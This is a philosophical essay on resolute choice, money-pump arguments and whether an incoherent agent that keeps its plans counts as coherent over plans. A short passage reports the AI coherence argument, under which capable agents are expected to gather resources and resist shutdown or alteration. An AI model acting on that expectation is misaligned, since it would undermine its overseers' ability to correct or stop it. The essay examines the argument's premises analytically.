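# Whether an incoherent agent that keeps to its plans is in effect a coherent agent over plans

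## The question and the terms needed to judge it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Its standard account, expected utility theory, requires an agent's preferences to fit together in particular ways. One traditional defence of this requirement is that an agent whose preferences clash can make a series of trades, each of which it finds attractive, and end up worse off than if it had done nothing. Some agents could avoid this without changing their preferences by considering the whole series in advance, choosing a plan for it and keeping to that plan.

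The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* entry describes Jay, who has three jobs to choose from. Job A is very stimulating and poorly paid, job B is somewhat stimulating and decently paid, and job C is dull and very well paid. Jay prefers A to B, because the rise in pay is too small to make up for the duller work, and he prefers B to C for a similar reason. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between those two is so large, and this makes his preferences circular.

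Suppose Jay holds a contract for job A, and a recruiter will offer him C in exchange for A, then B for C, then A for B plus a small fee. If the fee is small enough, each swap gives Jay something he prefers to what he holds, but taking all three leaves him with job A and less money. Philosophers call a sequence like this a money pump. But Jay knows about all three offers in advance. Before the first one, he decides to turn them all down, and he does so, keeping A without paying the fee.

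Jay's preferences over jobs are still incoherent. They still form a circle, and he turned down C while preferring it to A. The charge of incoherence is harder to sustain if we look at his preferences over plans. He surveyed what he could do, picked a plan that cost him nothing and carried it out, so perhaps his preferences over plans are orderly. But one choice on one occasion can't establish this, because orderly preferences would require his choices on many different occasions to be consistent with each other.

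### Prospects, trees and plans

A prospect is what a choice leads to. It may be a definite outcome (job A) or a lottery over outcomes (a one-in-two chance of job A, otherwise nothing). In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of expected utility theory, Gustafsson (2022) stipulates that the description of an outcome includes everything the agent cares about. So if Jay cares about keeping his resolutions, "job A, having kept my resolution" and plain "job A" are different outcomes, and his preferences may no longer form a circle once the outcomes are described in full.

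But the same move works for nearly any agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry points out that a sufficiently generous redescription can reconcile any apparent violation with expected utility theory, which then rules nothing out. Gustafsson proposes counting two outcomes as different only where a rational agent may care about the difference. People who reject his view of what a rational agent may care about will draw the line elsewhere, but they still need a line, because without one every agent would count as "coherent over plans".

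A decision tree is a diagram of a series of choices, with a branch for each option the agent has and for each way a chance event could turn out. A plan, or strategy, specifies what to choose at every choice point the agent might reach. Jaffray (2013) observes in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* that a plan and the outcomes of the chance events together determine the path through the tree, and therefore the result. So each plan has its own prospect, and an agent can compare plans as it compares anything else.

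The menu is the set of options, or of plans, available in a given problem. An agent's plan-level preference is its ranking of whole plans, as distinct from its ranking of the options open at one moment. One could list the plans in a table and treat the whole decision tree as a single choice among them. But Jaffray cautions that at any point the agent can carry out only the first step of a plan and must leave the rest to its later selves, which is where most of the difficulty starts.

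### Two strengths of coherence, and three ways to fall short

"Coherent" can mean two things here, one more demanding than the other.

The weaker condition is that the agent's preferences are ordered, meaning complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.

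The stronger is that the agent is expected-utility coherent. Its preferences are then ordered and also satisfy two further axioms. Independence requires that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, at the same odds, leaves their ranking unchanged: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a 30% chance of X (otherwise Z) to a 30% chance of Y (otherwise Z). Continuity rules out infinitely large differences in importance. Somebody who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but who would never accept any chance of sudden death, however tiny, for the sake of the second candy bar, violates it. For prospects with finitely many outcomes, an agent that satisfies all four axioms chooses as if it had attached a number u(o) to every outcome o and preferred whichever prospect has the higher average, weighted by probability:

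X is at least as preferred as Y exactly when Σ P(o in X) · u(o) ≥ Σ P(o in Y) · u(o).

That is what it means to maximise expected utility. An agent can have an ordered ranking without doing this, so evidence that a plan-keeping agent has an ordered ranking of plans would not settle whether the agent maximises expected utility.

Jay's circle is an example of cyclic preferences, which break transitivity. Preferential gaps are a different irregularity, and they break completeness. The encyclopedia's entry on dynamic choice gives the example of Kay, who is choosing between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month course in oil painting. She prefers neither to the other. She would like a seven-day holiday better than the six-day one, but she still does not prefer it to the painting course. If she had been indifferent between the original two options, the extra day would have made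 her prefer the holiday. This resistance to small improvements distinguishes a gap from a tie, and Gustafsson argues that without some such mark the distinction would make no practical difference to what an agent does.

The remaining kind of incoherence is a failure of independence. In Gustafsson's example, someone prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, to avoid the risk of ending up with nothing. But they prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because they might end up with nothing either way and the bigger prize looks worth having. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each option, so by independence the ranking should stay the same. Such a person may have no cycles or gaps in their preferences and be able to rank every lottery, yet still fail to maximise expected utility.

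### Three ways of choosing in sequence

How an agent with any of these preferences fares depends on how it handles a series of choices. Suppose Jay again has his contract for job A but faces a shorter decision tree. The recruiter first offers to swap A for B. If Jay accepts, the offers end. If he declines, the recruiter makes one last offer, to swap A for C. Jay knows all this from the start, and his preferences stay the same throughout.

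Under myopic choice, the agent treats each decision as if no other would follow. Myopic Jay compares A with B, prefers A and declines B. Then he compares A with C, prefers C and accepts it.

Under sophisticated choice, the agent predicts its later choices and reasons back from the end of the decision tree. Sophisticated Jay sees that he would take C at the second offer, so his choice at the first offer is between B and C. He accepts the first offer because he prefers B.

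Under resolute choice, an agent follows the plan it has adopted, even where it would have chosen differently without that plan. If Jay is resolute and has planned to decline both offers, he declines the second one, although he would have accepted C in exchange for A if he had made no plan.

| Way of choosing | B for A? | C for A? | Jay ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | declines | accepts | C |
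| Sophisticated | accepts | offer never comes | B |
| Resolute, having planned to keep A | declines | declines | A |

Each method leaves Jay with a different job, and for each of those jobs there is another in the tree that he prefers, so the example does not show that resolute choice is best. It does show how much the last row depends on the word "planned". The three plans in this tree lead to A, B and C, and if Jay ranks the plans by the jobs they lead to, his preferences among plans form the same circle. He prefers C to A, so something other than his keeping to plans has to explain why he adopted the plan of keeping A.

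A fourth label in the literature is naive choice, which the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory equates with myopic choice. Gustafsson's distinction between the two is useful here. A naive agent considers all the plans and picks one it likes, but ignores whether it will later depart from that plan. Naive Jay might decide to keep A, decline the first offer for that reason, and then take C. He and resolute Jay could adopt the same plan for the same reasons and differ only in whether they carry it out.

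Sophisticated choice, the orthodox method, rests on a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. On this principle, whether an option at a choice point is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach from there. When the recruiter offers Jay the second swap, job B is no longer available, so by separability he should decide between A and C just as he would if B had never been an option. Resolute choice rejects separability. Gustafsson's arguments against cycles, gaps and failures of independence all assume it, so their success depends on whether an agent may give it up.

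The rejection is easy to see in an example from Jaffray. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and the agent dislikes betting at unknown odds. After a coin toss, the agent must bet on a color. On heads, it can choose red or black, with a tiny sure bonus for choosing black; on tails, it can choose red or yellow, with the same bonus for yellow. Once the coin has landed, the agent prefers red, which has a known one-in-three chance. Before the toss, however, it prefers the plan "black on heads, yellow on tails". The coin evens out the unknown proportion, so this plan also has a one-in-three chance of winning, and it adds the bonus. A resolute agent adopts that plan and, on heads, bets on black.

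If only the tails branch changes, so that the alternative to red there is black again, the coin no longer evens anything out. The best plan is then probably to bet on red either way, so the resolute agent bets on red after heads. The choice after heads is the same in both trees, but the agent decides it differently because of what would have happened on tails, a branch it can no longer reach.

This oddity keeps the resolute agent from taking a bet that is sure to pay less than a plan it could have followed. In the first version of the tree, Jaffray also lets the agent take a different bet before the toss, one that wins in exactly the same cases as the black-and-yellow plan but with half the bonus. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would bet on red after the toss, prefers the early bet to that, and takes it. It gets less than the black-and-yellow plan would have paid, however the coin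 and the ball turn out. Decision theorists call such a choice dominated.

Jaffray credits the idea of resolute choice to Edward McClennen, who set it out in a 1990 book. McClennen thought of an agent over time as a group of selves who could "achieve a cooperative arrangement", with later selves honouring plans that serve them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proponents have typically used the idea to defend preferences that violate independence. This was the easiest case for it, because an agent whose only fault is violating independence can already rank any prospects, including those of whole plans. An agent like Jay or Kay cannot, so extending the idea to them takes further argument.

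The standard complaint about resolute choice is that it asks the agent to act against its own preference at the moment of acting, and it isn't obvious what "preference" would then mean. Philosophers disagree about what happens in an agent that keeps a plan this way. The encyclopedia suggests that defenders may be reading the decision tree differently, so that the agent isn't really free to choose again at the later "choice points". If so, the agent makes only one real choice, which is its choice of plan at the start, and its ranking of plans would be the one that matters for what it does.

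### What has to be settled

Whether an incoherent agent that keeps to its plans is in effect a coherent agent over plans comes apart into two questions.

One question is whether the agent has an ordered preference over plans. Avoiding a loss is weak evidence that he does. Jay may have a settled ranking of plans that he consults whenever he faces a new decision tree, or he may improvise, refusing whatever looks like a trap and otherwise following his circular preferences. The answer may also depend on how much a plan covers. Unlike a plan for every choice he will ever face, a plan for one afternoon with a recruiter leaves him free to choose quite differently next week.

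The other question is whether an agent able to rewrite itself would replace its old preferences with its ranking of plans, so that the ranking governed its later choices directly. An agent that already keeps its plans reliably could have such a ranking and see no point in making this change.

The question matters in practice to people who study advanced AI because of the coherence argument, which is familiar in the field. According to this argument, an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated courses of action. Very capable agents will not do that, so they will come to maximise expected utility. Many who accept the argument also expect such agents to gather resources and to resist being shut down or altered.

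Resolute choice bears on the first step. If a system can keep its preference cycles or gaps and still avoid every dominated course of action by sticking to plans, then pressure to avoid losses need not turn it into an expected-utility maximiser, and the prediction loses much of its support. But if it can do this in every situation only by ranking plans without cycles or gaps, and in a way that satisfies independence and continuity, then the prediction still holds, because the system maximises expected utility over plans.

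Showing that resolute choice is irrational would not decide between these. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational, but his claim is about what rationality requires, and he says explicitly that his argument against cyclic preferences is not meant to show that they are likely to have bad effects. A forecast about AI systems depends on what capable agents will do, and an agent might well keep its plans whether or not that is rational.

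## What adopting a plan changes in the agent

Jay's plan to keep job A helps him only if he carries it out, and philosophers disagree about what happens to his preferences when he does. A slightly longer decision tree illustrates the disagreement. Suppose that before making the two earlier offers (B for A and then, if Jay declines, C for A), the recruiter offers to go away for a small fee and leave Jay with A.

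Sophisticated Jay pays because if he refuses, he will end up with B, as he did in the shorter tree, and he prefers A minus a small fee to B. But he could have kept A without paying by turning down all three offers. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls this tree the Upfront Money Pump.

Resolute Jay turns down every offer. The last is the difficult one, because he holds A, could have C, and has preferred C to A all along. Gustafsson finds six accounts in the literature of what a resolute agent is doing at such a moment, and he rejects all six as defences against money pumps. The accounts matter here because they differ on which preferences Jay has at the last offer, and so on what about him could be coherent.

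### Overriding the old preferences

On the counter-preferential account, Jay follows his plan even though he prefers not to. Adopting the plan doesn't change his preferences. He still prefers C to A while he is turning C down, so his preferences remain incoherent and the plan overrides them.

Gustafsson objects that, given how he describes outcomes, Jay's preference for C already takes everything into account, and that Jay would be irrational to choose against it.

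Johanna Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) sets out a reply by the philosopher David Gauthier. Gauthier held that an action is rational if it accords with the procedure for deliberating that best serves the agent's preferences, even if another action would serve them better at the time. He started from Hume's example of two farmers whose fields ripen at different times. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer who gets help first will then have no reason to return it. The other foresees this and refuses to help, so both harvest alone. They would do better if the first farmer could sincerely promise to return the help, but he can do that only if he expects to see a reason to keep the promise when the time comes.

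When it is time to act on a promise or a resolution, Gauthier's agent compares how well it will do by carrying it out with how well it would have done without ever making one. If carrying it out is worse, the agent may do as it prefers. Otherwise it follows through. By this test Jay should keep A, because without a plan he would have paid the fee. But a plan to end up with C would also pass if he prefers C to A minus the fee, as he plausibly does. Jay can use the test to decide whether to keep a plan, but he needs something else to decide which plan to adopt.

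Gustafsson answers that the comparison no longer applies by the last offer, because the alternative to A is now C, which Jay prefers to A, rather than A minus the fee. Avoiding the fee may have been a good reason to adopt the plan, but it can't be a reason to keep to it once the fee is no longer at stake.

Thoma raises a different objection for cases in which the agent's preferences shift. Someone on a coffee break wants to watch one episode of a TV show and then get back to work, but after that episode she wants to watch another. The best procedure by her earlier preferences has her stop, and the best by her later preferences has her keep watching, so she has no fixed standard by which resisting temptation is best. Jay escapes this objection because his preferences never shift, although they are circular and so don't give him much of a standard either. Gauthier later doubted that his own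 argument covered temptation, because he thought people don't relate to their earlier selves as they do to other people.

The constraint account also leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but it takes away the agent's ability to act on them. Once Jay has adopted his plan, he can't accept C. Gustafsson finds this implausible as a description of planning, since someone who has made a plan can still depart from it, even if she never will. He adds that if Jay could remove his later options, doing so would be an extra option at the start, possibly with its own drawback. The original tree doesn't include that option. Similarly, Odysseus could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied, and those are different choices.

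If the constraint account were true, it would fit the idea that Jay is coherent over plans. His preference for C at the last offer would affect his behaviour no more than Odysseus's wish to join the Sirens affected the ship's course, so only his ranking of plans would matter. That ranking might still be bad, because being unable to depart from a plan does nothing to improve how he ranks plans.

### Replacing them

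McClennen's 1990 book gives the revision account. Rabinowicz explains in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that, on this account, committing to a plan changes an agent's later judgments of what is worth choosing. Once Jay has resolved to keep A, he prefers A to B, to C and to A minus the fee. The last offer doesn't tempt him, so he needs no willpower to refuse it.

On this account, the agent really has changed its preferences. Gustafsson argues that if an agent has to give up its circular preferences to escape exploitation, there was something wrong with them, so "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". He is equally untroubled by evidence that real people don't let anyone pump them for money indefinitely, because if they escape by revising their preferences, they have learned that their original preferences were flawed.

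Revision is therefore the most direct way for Jay to become coherent, but the coherence may not last. The account requires his preferences to change only at the later choice points of this tree. When another recruiter calls next week, his preferences may be circular again, and he may then adopt a plan under which he prefers C to everything else. His preferences would be orderly on each occasion, but no single ordering would hold across occasions.

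Gustafsson makes the same complaint here as he made about constraint. Jay could turn down the first offer with or without revising his preferences, so revising them is an additional option that the original tree didn't include. Rabinowicz rejects this complaint. He would accept it if adopting and following a plan were one decision, but a resolute agent faces a new decision at each step and could depart from the plan at any of them. This reply works for people, who do waver, but it is less convincing for an agent whose later steps are settled once it has adopted a plan.

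An agent that closes a preferential gap changes its preferences, just as Jay does. Its revision might seem milder, because it could leave two options unranked until it has to choose between them and only then form a preference. Gustafsson replies that an agent has a gap only if it would rank neither option at least as high as the other after comparing them, so options it hasn't yet compared don't count.

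Even if Jay's preferences over jobs changed, that might not be enough to hold him to a plan. Rabinowicz imagines an exploiter who repeats any offer that the agent declines. Suppose an agent plans to accept the second of three offers, knowing that it will get the same offer again at the third stage. It could wait until then to accept and still get the outcome it planned. To rule out even this harmless departure from the plan, the agent must care about how it reaches the outcome as well as the outcome itself.

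### Changing what the agent ranks

McClennen later suggested that an agent might have a second-order preference, a preference about how it acts on its other preferences. Jay would still prefer C to A, but he would also prefer to be steadfast, and this would lead him to keep A. According to Rabinowicz, McClennen thought the right account would probably combine this idea with changes in preference and limits on what the agent can do, and admitted he had not worked out a version that fully satisfied him.

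Gustafsson objects that the axioms of expected utility theory apply to an agent's overall preferences. If steadfastness matters to Jay, it belongs in those preferences and therefore in the description of the outcomes, which makes a second layer of preference unnecessary.

That leads to the fine-grained account, which counts whether the agent kept to its plan as part of the outcome. At the last offer, Jay compares "A, having kept my plan" with "C, having broken it" and prefers the first. He can still prefer C to A when the plan is left out of the description. His choice now matches his preferences, but only because he is ranking different outcomes.

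The economist Mark Machina defended a version of this account. In his best-known example, a mother has a treat she can't divide and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. The coin lands in Abigail's favour. The mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat, though without the toss she would have been indifferent. Her preference seems reasonable, and it seems to depend on a branch of the decision tree she can no longer reach. Machina held more generally that a risk someone has borne remains relevant after it has passed, because the person has, in a sense, already consumed it.

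Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness. Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it through favouritism, and the mother may rank the two differently without looking back at the decision tree. So he accepts a finer description of her outcomes but not of Jay's, because he doesn't think a rational agent may care about a plan for its own sake. Whatever reasons Jay had for the plan no longer apply at the last offer, and having adopted it is not itself a reason to follow it. Jay already preferred C to A when he adopted the plan.

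A strong preference against falling for money pumps doesn't help Jay either. Suppose he has already traded A away and can now pay to get it back. He can no longer keep it for free, so in Gustafsson's view, refusing to pay just because he once could have gives weight to a sunk cost. Gustafsson concedes that this restricts what people may rationally prefer, which a purely formal decision theory would not do. Anyone who thinks keeping one's word to oneself has value has reason to reject the restriction.

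But such a reader faces another difficulty, because "A, having kept my plan" can only occur in a tree in which Jay had a plan to keep. As Gustafsson notes, once outcomes include facts about the rest of the tree, they fit into fewer trees, and the original money pumps may no longer be possible. Some of the choices that would have revealed a circle in Jay's preferences also become impossible, and Jay may count as coherent partly for that reason.

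### Deciding only what preference leaves open

On the conservative account, which Gustafsson draws from an earlier paper by Rabinowicz, an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This doesn't help Jay, because he prefers C at the last offer and so takes it. He can foresee this, so he pays the fee at the start.

The conservative account can help Kay, who has a gap in her preferences between a painting course and a beach holiday of either six or seven days. She is first offered the seven-day holiday. She declines it, planning to take the course, and must then choose between the course and the six-day holiday. She has no preference between these two, so without a plan she might pick the six-day holiday, having just turned down a better one. If she follows the conservative account, she takes the course. She never acts against a preference, and the gap in her preferences remains.

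Gustafsson accepts that keeping to one's plan would block his money pump for gaps if rationality required it, but he doubts that it does. Kay's only reason for not planning on the six-day holiday was that she could have had the seven-day one. That reason no longer applies at the second choice, so he sees nothing irrational in switching to the six-day holiday then. Even if he is right, an agent might keep to its plan out of habit, which would protect Kay just as well as a requirement would.

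On the conservative account, adopting a plan therefore changes the agent less than it does on any of the others. Kay still follows her old preferences wherever she has them, and she follows the plan where she has none. Whether her choices would then form a complete ranking of plans depends on how she picks the plans.

### Why a later self would cooperate

McClennen's cooperation between earlier and later selves requires a plan that satisfies what he called "intrapersonal optimality". Adrian Piper explains in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that the plan must be defensible from the standpoints of both the self who makes it and the self who carries it out. McClennen argues for this on the grounds that coordinating over time saves resources that both selves value.

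The TV viewer, for example, prefers watching one episode to watching none, both before and after the first episode. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would go on to watch a second, the outcome she likes least at the start, so she watches nothing. Both of her selves would have done better with a plan to watch one episode and stop. Jaffray compares sophisticated choice to game theory's solution for players who don't cooperate. He thinks successive selves are better placed to cooperate than strangers, because they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from each other.

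Thoma argues that this cooperation can't be plausibly explained if the agent's preferences are the standard of what serves it. One problem is that the later self has already had its episode by the time it has to do its part and switch off the TV.

Jay's selves share all of their preferences, so they agree that A is better than A minus the fee, and any arrangement between them would rule out paying the fee. But the preferences they share are circular, so they have no way to settle on A over C.

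When the selves differ, the plan they settle on may not be any self's favourite. Rabinowicz discusses an agent facing three bets. Its earlier self likes the first two and dislikes the third, while its later self likes the first and third and dislikes the second. McClennen might have this agent take only the first bet, as a compromise. The ranking of plans would then belong to the selves jointly, and groups don't always have orderly preferences. If three selves ranked three plans ABC, BCA and CAB, and settled each pair by majority vote, they would jointly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

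In a chapter on self-control, Natalie Gold treats the person over time as something like a team. She borrows from team reasoning, a theory meant to explain cooperation in groups, which allows teams as well as individuals to be agents. On a view like hers, an orderly ranking of plans could belong to the whole person while each momentary self kept its own preferences.

### Resoluteness as a useful ability

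Rabinowicz agrees with McClennen that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, provided at least one of the available outcomes counts as worth choosing, but he denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute. He thinks of resoluteness as self-control over time. People have it in different degrees, usually more over short periods than long ones, and they can train it. What is rational for me to do now depends on what I believe and value now. If I can control my later choices, I should take that into account, but I am not irrational if I can't.

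He supports this by comparing a person to a family with shared assets. Suppose a couple owns x and could swap it for y or z. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, but her husband prefers z to y. An exploiter lets the wife trade x for y, the husband y for z, and the wife z for x, charging for each trade. The couple end up where they started with less money, though neither has circular preferences and each trade was reasonable for the person who made it. It would be good for them to coordinate, but neither is irrational for failing to. Rabinowicz thinks the same of a person whose successive selves don't coordinate.

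McClennen and Gauthier argued that resoluteness is rational because resolute agents do better. Verbeek disputes this inference in *Justifying Rational Choice* (2007). He draws on David Velleman's point that picking the correct procedure for choosing is not a practical choice that one could make by asking which procedure gives the best results. If it were, one would already need a procedure for making it, so the argument would be circular. Verbeek concludes that success matters in assessing a procedure but is neither necessary nor sufficient to make it rational.

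Rabinowicz recommends "wise choice", in which an agent chooses only among the plans that it expects to carry out if it adopts them. Jay may plan to keep A only if he knows that he will turn down C. In *Between Sophistication and Resolution* (2020), Rabinowicz adds that one can redescribe the decision problem so that wise choice becomes ordinary sophisticated choice, but that this has drawbacks and limits. For the question of coherence, wise choice means that an agent's ranking may include plans that it can't use. Two agents could rank every plan alike and still behave differently because one has more self-control.

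### A ranking built from the plan

Roy, in *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, shows how to construct an orderly ranking from a plan the agent has adopted. He follows the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions are not a kind of desire. A person's desires can conflict, but her intentions have to be consistent with each other. Roy therefore keeps the ranking based on the agent's preferences separate from the one based on its intentions.

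In his model, a plan picks out a set of prizes that the agent intends to get. The utility function for the plan is very simple:

u(x) = 1 if x is one of the intended prizes, and u(x) = 0 otherwise.

The expected utility of a lottery is then the probability that it delivers an intended prize. If Jay has planned to keep job A, then A scores 1 and B and C score 0. This ranking is not cyclic, and Jay can have it while his ordinary preferences over the jobs remain cyclic.

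However, the plan-based ranking in Roy's construction is incomplete, though he takes it to be complete. He defines it state by state, so that one lottery ranks at least as high as another when it gives at least as good a chance of an intended prize in every state the agent is considering. Suppose Jay is applying for job A and doesn't know whether the firm will expand. One way of applying gives him an 80% chance of the job if it does and 20% if it doesn't, and another gives him 40% either way. Neither is at least as good in both states, so the definition leaves them unranked. The utility function does rank them, because it averages the chances across states. If expansion is as likely as not, the averages are 50% and 40%, so the first application ranks higher.

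Roy's theorem also needs strong assumptions about how an agent's plans for different events fit together, and he doubts that one of them applies to all agents. He describes the result as "no more than a 'coarse-grained' utility function". In earlier work, he argued that ideal agents do not need a separate scale for intentions.

Even with these problems fixed, the construction wouldn't support the claim about Jay. It ranks prospects by how well they serve the plan he has already adopted, but it doesn't rank the plan of keeping A against the plan of taking C. If he switches to the plan of taking C tomorrow, C will score 1 and A will score 0, and the new ranking will be as orderly as the old one. Any agent with a goal has a ranking of this sort, so having one doesn't make an agent coherent over plans.

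The six accounts differ in what they would need to add:

| Account | Do the agent's preferences change? | Could "coherent over plans" be literally true? |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | No. The plan overrides them. | Yes, if the agent has a separate, ordered ranking of plans. Its old preferences stay incoherent. |
| Revision | Yes. | Yes, but across many trees only if the new preferences last and fit together. |
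| Constraint | No. The agent can't act on them. | Yes, if its ranking of plans is ordered. No other ranking would affect what it does. |
| Second-order | The old ones stay, and a preference for steadfastness joins them. | Only if steadfastness counts in the overall ranking, which turns this into the fine-grained account. |
| Fine-grained | The agent ranks outcomes that include whether it kept its plan. | Yes, but of the redescribed outcomes. |
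| Conservative | No. The plan decides only where they are silent. | Not for an agent like Jay, who abandons the plan. For an agent like Kay, only if she also ranks the plans completely. |

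## Ranking the plans when preferences run in a cycle

To be coherent over plans, Jay needs a ranking of them that doesn't run in a cycle. He can commit to a plan without such a ranking, because committing to a plan doesn't determine how it compares with the others. In the recruiter's shorter tree, ranking the plans by the jobs they led to reproduced the cycle in his preferences over jobs. This happens in any tree where he can reach all three jobs.

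### What the ranking of plans inherits

A prospect is reachable if some plan in the decision tree leads to it. Suppose an agent ranks plans by their prospects, so that it likes plan p at least as much as plan q exactly when it likes p's prospect at least as much as q's. Then its ranking of the plans is complete and transitive exactly when its ranking of the reachable prospects is.

The agent's preferences over plans are complete if and only if its preferences over reachable prospects are complete. If the agent can compare every pair of reachable prospects, it can compare any two plans by comparing the prospects they lead to. Conversely, suppose the agent can compare every pair of plans. For any two reachable prospects X and Y, some plan leads to X and some plan leads to Y, so the agent can compare X with Y by comparing those plans.

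The agent's ranking of plans is transitive if and only if its ranking of reachable prospects is. Suppose the ranking of prospects is transitive, and the agent likes plan p at least as much as q and q at least as much as r. Then it likes p's prospect at least as much as q's, and q's at least as much as r's. By transitivity, it likes p's prospect at least as much as r's, so it likes p at least as much as r. The converse works the same way, starting from three reachable prospects and choosing a plan that leads to each.

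So planning lets Jay make his choice at the start, with everything in view, but it doesn't repair his ranking.

The result concerns only prospects the agent can reach in the given tree. In a tree where Jay can end up only with A or B, his ranking of plans is ordered, with plans that lead to A on top. In a tree with chance events, a plan leads to a lottery, so the agent's ranking has to be orderly over lotteries as well as definite outcomes.

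### The Upfront Money Pump, plan by plan

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) is the source of the tree in which the recruiter first offers to go away for a fee. If Jay pays at node 1, he is left with A less the fee, written A−. At node 2 he can accept B, and at node 3 he can accept C or A. Accepting any offer ends the tree. The fee is small enough that Jay prefers A− to B, and he prefers C to both A and A−.

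If Jay uses backward induction, the reasoning behind sophisticated choice, he pays the fee. He would take C at node 3, so he would take B at node 2, and he pays because he prefers A− to B.

An older money pump by Rabinowicz, in which the exploiter repeats any offer that the agent declines, also works against agents that use backward induction. But it requires the agent to predict what it would do after choosing irrationally, and an agent that had just chosen irrationally might have reason to doubt that it would choose well later. The Upfront Money Pump avoids this problem because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the tree. Suppose it were rational for Jay to decline the first two offers. He would then reach node 3 without having chosen irrationally, and he would take C. But he could foresee this at node 2, where he prefers B to C, so declining B would have been irrational.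 So if it were rational to reach node 2, he would take B there. He could foresee that at node 1, where he prefers A− to B, so declining to pay would have been irrational too.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the tree to cycles of any length by adding an offer for each extra option. They also show that if each preference in the cycle still holds when the preferred option costs one cent more, a long enough series of offers can make the agent pay more than a million dollars at the first node.

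Now suppose Jay compares whole plans. There are four of them:

| Plan | Leads to | Jay prefers it to the plans for | He likes it less than the plans for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at node 1 | A− | B | A, C |
| Decline once, then take B | B | C | A, A− |
| Decline twice, then take C | C | A, A− | B |
| Decline everything | A | A−, B | C |

Every plan has a better one listed in the last column, so none is best. Resolute Jay's plan to keep A is better than paying the fee, but he would rather take C, which also avoids the fee.

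Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, considers a similar remedy for an agent called George, whose cyclic preferences Sobel thinks can be reasonable. George uses backward induction, and Rabinowicz's older money pump ruins him. Sobel asks whether choosing among courses of action instead of single acts would help George, and answers "Possibly not." George would be safe if he could choose a course of action resolutely, but Sobel regards lacking that capacity as a misfortune rather than a fault. The table shows that when Jay widens his options, he has more to compare but still lacks a best plan to be resolute about.

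### Picking a plan when there is no best one

The usual rule for choosing from a menu is to pick an option only if you prefer no other available option to it. This rule forbids all four of Jay's plans. To adopt one for a reason, he needs a different rule, and his preferences between pairs of jobs don't supply it.

Rabinowicz starts from an agent's judgments about which options are worth choosing from each menu, and defines preference by its judgments about menus of two. An agent prefers C to A if it thinks only C is worth choosing from a menu of A and C. Preferences defined this way leave open what is worth choosing from a larger menu. He calls a cycle benign if something is worth choosing when all the options in it are available, and vicious if nothing is. A resolute agent with a vicious cycle has no plan that it could justify adopting. McClennen avoided this difficulty by assuming that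 an agent always finds something on the menu worth choosing.

One candidate for the missing rule allows any option in the top cycle, the smallest non-empty group of options such that the agent prefers no option outside the group to any option inside it. If the group contains A, it must also contain C, because Jay prefers C to A. It must then contain B, which he prefers to C, and A−, which he prefers to B. Starting from any other option also gives all four. The rule therefore allows Jay to pay the fee, even though he could keep A for nothing.

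The uncovered set is more selective. One option covers another if the agent prefers it to the other and also prefers it to everything that the other is preferred to. A covers A−, because Jay prefers A to A−, and the only thing he likes less than A− is B, which he also likes less than A. Nothing covers the remaining three:

- Only C is preferred to A. But A is preferred to B, and C is not, so C doesn't cover A.
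- A and A− are preferred to B. But B is preferred to C, and neither of them is.
- Only B is preferred to C. But C is preferred to A, and B is not.

So if Jay chooses only uncovered options, he is left with A, B and C. The rationale for this rule is that there seems to be no reason to pick a covered option when the one that covers it is available. The result depends on Jay's preferring C to A−. If he preferred A− to C, A would no longer cover A−, but it would be strange for him to prefer C to A and also prefer A with a fee to C.

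Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, offer a method that leads to the same three plans. They describe an agent with two rankings. The first covers the comparisons it finds easy, and is transitive but may be incomplete. The second covers all its pairwise choices, and is complete but may be cyclic. The agent discards any option that the first ranking places below another, then takes the top cycle of what remains. Jay presumably finds it easy to rank A above A with a fee (A−), so he discards A−. A, B and C remain, and all three are in the top cycle. On this description Jay has one ranking without a cycle, but it doesn't rank A, B and C against each other.

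A rule for picking plans doesn't protect Jay unless he also keeps to the plan he picks. The first recruiter he met offered him C for A, then B for C, then A for B plus a fee. The reachable outcomes are again A, B, C and A−, so Jay may plan to make two trades and stop at B. Once he has B, however, he can reach only B and A−. A is no longer available to cover A−, so if he applies the rule again, he pays the fee. *Money-Pump Arguments* shows in this way that naive choice fails even with a sensible selection rule.

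Gustafsson also considers a halfway position called self-regulation. A self-regulating agent avoids, where it can, any step that may lead to an outcome it would not have picked from the full menu. In the Upfront Money Pump, this stops Jay from paying at node 1. Gustafsson responds with a tree that includes a lottery. Jay holds a ticket that gives him an equal chance of jobs A, B and C, and he can pay one fee now to keep it and receive no offers to swap. If he refuses, the recruiter waits for the draw and then, for two fees, offers him C if he drew A, A if he drew B, or B if he drew C. In this case, Jay's preferences are strong enough that he would accept any of these swaps. He can foresee that swapping whatever he draws would leave him with the same chance of each job, minus two fees, so he pays the one fee now. Self-regulation doesn't stop him, because he expects to lose money either way.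 If he had been able to plan never to swap and stick to that plan, he would have paid nothing.

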